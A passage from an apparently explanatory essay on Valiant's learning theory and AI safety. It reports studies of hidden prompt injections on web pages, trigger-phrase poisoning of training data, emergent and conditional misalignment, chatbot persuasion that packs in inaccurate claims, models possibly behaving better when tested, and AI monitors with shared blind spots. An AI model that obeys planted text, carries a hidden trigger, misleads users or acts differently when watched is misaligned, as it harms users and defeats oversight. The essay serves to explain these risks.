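Planted instructions are already on the web, though they are rare. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known phrases and found confirmed cases on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. The search will have missed any that used unfamiliar wording. With two further sources, they collected 15,387 planted instructions, about 70% of them in parts of a page that human visitors never see. Site owners wrote many of these to keep AI systems from using their content.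 On a single site, 540 pages carried a hidden instruction for AI systems to treat the page as the authority on its subject and trust no other source. Whoever wrote it was trying to set the machine's belief choice policy. In tests, smaller models obeyed planted text up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text, but only about 1% of the time or less when the page kept its structure, which gives a model some clue to where each sentence comes from.

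So agents do need a policy, and they have the beginnings of one. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) reports tests in which two models, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, followed planted content in about 12% to 13% of runs without added defences. When they visibly resisted, they nearly always appealed to whatever source the task had designated as the authority, which is belief choice by source. They were most likely to flag the text as manipulative when it tried to change their goal, and less likely when it misstated the facts of the situation. False facts are closer to what worried Valiant, and they are harder for a machine to notice than false orders because they look like the other facts in an email.

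Even the curated training data that Valiant had in mind is open to tampering. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much bad text it takes. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and mixed in documents where a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it, but 100 documents were not enough. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which didn't protect them, even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the biggest model's training text. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need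 a fixed percentage of the data, so that larger models would be harder to corrupt.

Gibberish is only a nuisance, and 13 billion parameters is small compared with the leading models. But Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in a more worrying case, when they fine-tuned a safety-trained model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the planted behavior.

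A planted trigger deliberately creates the death-cap problem. The model errs only on inputs containing a phrase that only the attacker uses, so its average performance doesn't reveal the errors. Curators can't find the planted documents by reading everything, because one person reading without a break would need more than a thousand years to finish the largest model's training text. Developers have to rely on automatic filters and the reputation of their sources, so curation at this scale is largely belief choice too.

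### People as easy prey

Machines share this weakness with us. In his summary of the book, Valiant calls people "easy prey to those who seek to influence us" and traces this to evolution. When our ancestors learned to find food or shelter, nobody was deceiving them about what food or shelter was, so they did well to trust their senses. Now many people manufacture information to change what others believe. This evolutionary account is a little too simple, since camouflaged predators deceive the senses and people have presumably lied for as long as they have talked. The five-year-olds' preference for accurate strangers suggests we have some defences. But these defences depend on knowing a person's record, and much of what we now read comes from people we have never met.

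Researchers can use chatbots to measure how easily a stranger can persuade us. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in Science, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after chatting, for about nine minutes on average, with a model instructed to persuade them of it. Compared with people who had no such conversation, they moved an average of 9.4 points towards the position. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed 26.5 points. When they contacted some participants a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

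Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. The models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with facts and figures, but these became less reliable as their number grew. In the most persuasive conditions, a model made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation and 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. This meant six or seven false claims per conversation instead of about one. The falsehoods don't seem to have done the persuading, since a model told to make things up was no more convincing. The number of claims mattered more, and nobody can check 22 claims in nine minutes. This is very close to Valiant's point that we absorb information much faster than we can evaluate it.

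It is reasonable for an individual participant to change their mind after hearing many facts, most of them true, and doing so hardly makes them prey. But the researchers had chosen the model's position in advance, and a model arguing for an assigned position can pick the facts that suit it. It is less clear how much of this happens outside experiments, where people aren't paid to discuss politics with a chatbot.

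Valiant says the weakness is human and older than the technology. "We could have been fooled by older methods as well," he told Carroll. A follow-up experiment lets us separate this human weakness from what the technology adds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI against champion debaters who had prepared in advance and stood to win cash prizes, and the AI moved people 4.6 points further. The debaters typically took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 almost at once. After the debaters had practised against the AI and studied its replies, it still beat them by 4.1 points. But when the researchers held it to human speed and length, its advantage disappeared.

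Valiant is therefore right that AI didn't create the weakness, since a good debater typing at an ordinary pace can exploit it just as well. But he is too quick to play down the new technology. There are few champion debaters, and each can hold only so many conversations, whereas a campaign can run as many chatbots as it can pay for. In the same series of experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to charity. Slowing the AI down removed its advantage without making anybody harder to fool, which suggests that educating people isn't the only remedy.

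## How Valiant would keep machines safe: teaching, sound reasoning, testing and limits on control

Valiant explicitly proposes two precautions for AI. He told Carroll that people should test it thoroughly, as drug companies test new medicines, and he told Kawasaki that people shouldn't give a machine control if they are unsure what it will do. His theory also implies that people should choose carefully what machines learn and make their reasoning reliable, but he doesn't present either mainly as a safety measure. In his 2024 paper, he treats training data and teaching materials as design choices, like the amount of memory in a computer. He developed Robust Logic to make machines more dependable.

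### Choosing what machines learn

"Someone has to decide the content of the education," Valiant told Carroll. A system that takes instruction as well as learning from examples depends on everything people tell it, not just on its training set. The more educable a machine is, the more ways people can get its education wrong.

Valiant doesn't know what machines should be taught. He told Kawasaki that a language model can pick up a political slant from its training text, and that people with different politics would want to train it differently. He sees the same problem in schools, since "no one knows what the best beliefs are to instill in people". Developers can make some progress without solving this problem, just as a school can teach children not to steal while their parents disagree about taxes. Developers also need to know whether a machine has learned what they meant to teach.

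In his 2013 book, *Probably Approximately Correct*, Valiant suggested that AI researchers should think hard about how they present teaching materials, as schools do when they move from simple concepts to complex ones. Peter McCluskey doubted this in a 2016 review on his blog, Bayesian Investor. He pointed out that children develop much of their intelligence before school age, with little guidance about what to learn first. He added that AI seemed to be advancing through better use of unsupervised learning, which doesn't need a teacher to label the data.

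McCluskey was largely right about the order of individual texts. Nine years later, *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) still described easy-to-hard ordering as underexplored in pretraining, the first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. It did find such an order useful as a warm-up. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with three orders based on linguistic difficulty and found that the choice made less difference to how stably larger models trained. But developers do arrange training in broad stages. They commonly start with web text, move on to a smaller amount of better text, and then use example conversations and pairs of better and worse answers. Valiant's comparison with a school fits this practice fairly well.

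Pretraining data can affect a model's behaviour much later. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the material about AI in their training data. The first model's data was ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, including fictional villains such as HAL. For the other two, they kept the ordinary text and added millions of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total. These showed AI systems in difficult situations, behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's. The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with a good and a bad option. In one, the model had to choose whether to make a successor model follow its developers' official specification or secretly keep the current model's values.

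| What the model read about AI | Bad choices in scenarios like those in the added documents | Bad choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus examples of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus examples of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

The good examples helped even in scenarios the documents didn't cover, so the model had not just memorised answers. They also worked much better than filtering. Many of them show an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it, whereas the model trained on filtered text had rarely encountered such situations. If this holds for larger models, developers should let a machine read about bad conduct, provided it also reads why to reject it.

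All four models then went through the same further training, which included safety examples. When given a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model trained on examples of good behaviour still did far better than the one trained on ordinary text. It made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34%. But the model trained on extra examples of bad behaviour also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may correct bad behaviour more easily when a model has already been trained on many examples of it.

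These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat the training and measure chance variation in the results. It is also unclear when such lessons should come. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the good examples in the last 1% of pretraining, while *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) cites work in which earlier safety training made models more robust. The experiment also doesn't answer Valiant's question about the best beliefs. In the successor scenario, the "good" choice was to follow the developers' specification, but somebody still has to decide what goes into it.

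### Lessons that spread

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model can learn far more than its teachers intended. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on thousands of requests for code, each paired with an answer with an undisclosed security flaw. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

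Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how common emergent misalignment is. They trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. One test asked the models to complete a sentence about what they would do if someone they trusted betrayed them. The DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code would "end the friendship", while the one trained on insecure code would track the person down with a gun. GPT-4o showed the effect, but only two of the 12 open models showed it consistently, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found it in all four models it tested, including two open ones above that size. The original result was also less dramatic than it first looked. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the rate of harmful answers was 20% on eight questions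 Betley's team picked afterwards, but 6% on the 48 questions the team had fixed in advance.

PAC learning helps explain why this can happen. The rules "write insecure code" and "harm the user" agree on every training example, so the examples don't show which one the model's teachers meant. The PAC guarantee covers new requests for code, where the two rules still agree, but not questions about friendship.

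In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence that the model instead generalises from bad answers to the sort of character who would give them. They produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Inside these models, the researchers found a pattern of activity linked to a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced the bad behaviour.

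A careful teacher can limit the damage by stopping training early. Schreiber and Goldstein saved versions of each model during training and found that it learned to write insecure code before it became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven training runs where this emergent misalignment arose, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. But the good examples that Tice and colleagues added during pretraining did not prevent emergent misalignment.

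Developers who read the lessons beforehand may not be able to tell what a machine will learn from them, either. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers told one model that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue lists of numbers. A second model, trained only on those numbers, sometimes came to favour cats too. The paper attributes this to LoRA, a method of further training that takes less compute because it adjusts only a small set of added parameters, so other methods may avoid the problem. Even so, developers who choose the lessons have a lot of influence over a machine's average behaviour but much less control over the rule it learns.

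### Reasoning from uncertain rules

A well-taught machine can still go wrong when it combines what it has learned. Robust Logic puts a bound on this error. Suppose that a conclusion depends on k rules, and that rule i is wrong in a fraction ε_i of cases. The conclusion can be wrong only if at least one rule is wrong, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the separate error rates:

$$P(\text{conclusion is right}) \ge 1 - (\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_k)$$

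In the example from Valiant's 2026 paper, two rules that are each 90% accurate therefore give a conclusion that is at least 80% reliable. By the same arithmetic, ten rules at 99% give at least 90%, but ten at 90% give no guarantee, because the bound has to allow for the worst case, where each rule fails in different situations. The conclusion may still be right quite often. All ten rules would hold about 35% of the time if their errors were independent, and 90% of the time if the errors always occurred together.

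Long chains of rules also need a lot of evidence. For a ten-rule conclusion to be 95% reliable, each rule must be right 99.5% of the time. If each rule were as complicated as the mushroom picker's, then by the earlier formula each would need about 5,800 examples instead of 532 to keep the same overall confidence.

The bound assumes a stable distribution, so the rules must stay as accurate on the scenes where the machine applies them as on the scenes it learned from, even after other rules have added predictions. Ana's rules about restaurants, for example, may all fail in the week of a street festival. Valiant writes that reasoning is "most vital for novel situations", where the reasoner has little similar experience, but the assumption is least secure in those situations. The bound also measures only accuracy, so a machine with harmful aims could use sound reasoning to pursue them more effectively.

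In 2024 Valiant told Carroll that such reasoning would probably start in limited fields, because a system that talks about everything would need a prohibitive amount of computation. In May 2026 he proposed an approach for language models that needs less computation, in which a separate program recodes text to make relationships explicit before the model reads it. The program would attach a few extra tokens, probably fewer than ten, to each original one. In "Bob insulted Joe", it would tag Bob as someone who insults and Joe as someone who is insulted. If the text also said that Sue likes Joe, it would tag Sue as liking someone and Joe as liked.

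To predict that Sue will take revenge on Bob, the model then needs to find four tags in the right places: an insulter, a person who is both insulted and liked, and somebody who likes. The whole rule becomes a list of alternatives, each a short AND-rule. Valiant showed in 1984 that rules of this form are feasible to learn if the length of the AND-rules is fixed. The model would also produce tags along with its words, so it could carry the relationships forward. Valiant argues that current models lose whatever they had worked out about these relationships each time they predict another token.

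But separate tags don't record who goes with whom. If the text adds that Joan likes Bill, the simple rule would wrongly predict that Joan will take revenge too. Valiant replies that a trained network would learn whatever rule works on real text, and that the system could decline to make predictions in such passages. Standard language models also need a lot of computation because they compare every token with every other, so text ten times as long needs a hundred times as many comparisons. Valiant hopes that explicit relationships will make learning easy enough for simpler networks.

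The paper reports no experiments on the recoding, and Valiant writes that the proposal needs them. In 2008 he and Loizos Michael showed that chaining learned rules could improve the prediction of missing words, but only on a small scale and with an encoding that would grow too large for long texts. The proposal is therefore a reasoned plan for making models more reliable, but there is little evidence yet that it would work.

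### Testing machines like drugs

Valiant told Carroll that the pharmaceutical industry can't predict whether a new drug will succeed, so it tests drugs very thoroughly and accepts that the tests may not be foolproof. He thinks AI calls for similar "common sense precautions". The comparison is attractive because a trial can work without a full understanding of the drug. If Valiant was too optimistic about how well people would understand machines, testing could partly make up for what they don't understand.

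PAC learning shows how much a clean test is worth. When a model is finished, there is only one candidate rule left to examine, so ln|H| is zero and the earlier formula becomes

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

With ε at 0.001 and δ at 0.05, this gives about 3,000 tests. If the model passes them all, its makers can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in a thousand similar cases. But the result covers only cases like the ones in the test.

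That last condition is easy to miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the same questions mentioned fishing or the sea, some answers were misaligned, including 8.7% of its replies to a user who was bored on a fishing trip. Mixing insecure code with good conversations had a larger effect. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, less than 0.4% of the model's answers were misaligned in the standard test, but 25% were when it had to format its answers like code.

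This also weakens an encouraging result from OpenAI, where Wang and colleagues found that 200 good examples were enough to suppress emergent misalignment after training on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 and still found bad behaviour when the prompt resembled the original coding tasks. Training on good examples can thus make a model pass its tests without removing all of the bad behaviour. Here ordinary training created the trigger by accident, without the attacker needed for the planted triggers described earlier.

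Unlike a drug, a language model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would elsewhere, which would make even a large and varied test misleading. The UK AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. Testers can respond by making tests more realistic and by watching models after release, just as doctors continue to report a drug's side effects. They also need to repeat the tests when somebody trains a model further, because a few thousand examples can change its behaviour, whereas a drug stays the same after its trial.

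### Withholding control

Valiant told Kawasaki that if people don't give a machine control, it will do things we understand. But he told Carroll to expect "a mixed economy" in which machines do many of the things people do now, and said we shouldn't be upset by it, so he can't mean that people should delegate nothing. His theory also guarantees little about any single case, so nobody can be completely sure what a learned system will do next. A workable version of his rule would match a machine's powers to the harm it could do. For example, an assistant that drafts payments for a person to approve needs less trust than one that sends them without approval.

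Companies are deploying AI agents without the assurance Valiant asks for. AISI reports that companies increasingly use agents for long tasks and with growing autonomy, although developers can't yet guarantee that the agents will always behave as intended. In recent incidents, including one during AISI's own testing, agents have acted in unintended ways.

The bound on chained reasoning shows why long tasks are a particular problem. If an agent takes 100 steps and each is 99% reliable, the error rates add up to 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing. If a person checks the work after every ten steps and catches any mistake, each stretch is at least 90% reliable and errors don't carry over to the next. But checking takes up the time the agent was supposed to save.

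Companies therefore typically use one AI agent to watch another, according to AISI. This can help because a harmful action then gets through only if the agent goes wrong and the monitor misses it. The protection is weaker if both models have the same blind spots, for instance because they learned from similar data. The monitor also needs the power to stop the agent, so people have to ask Valiant's question about the monitor too before giving it that power.
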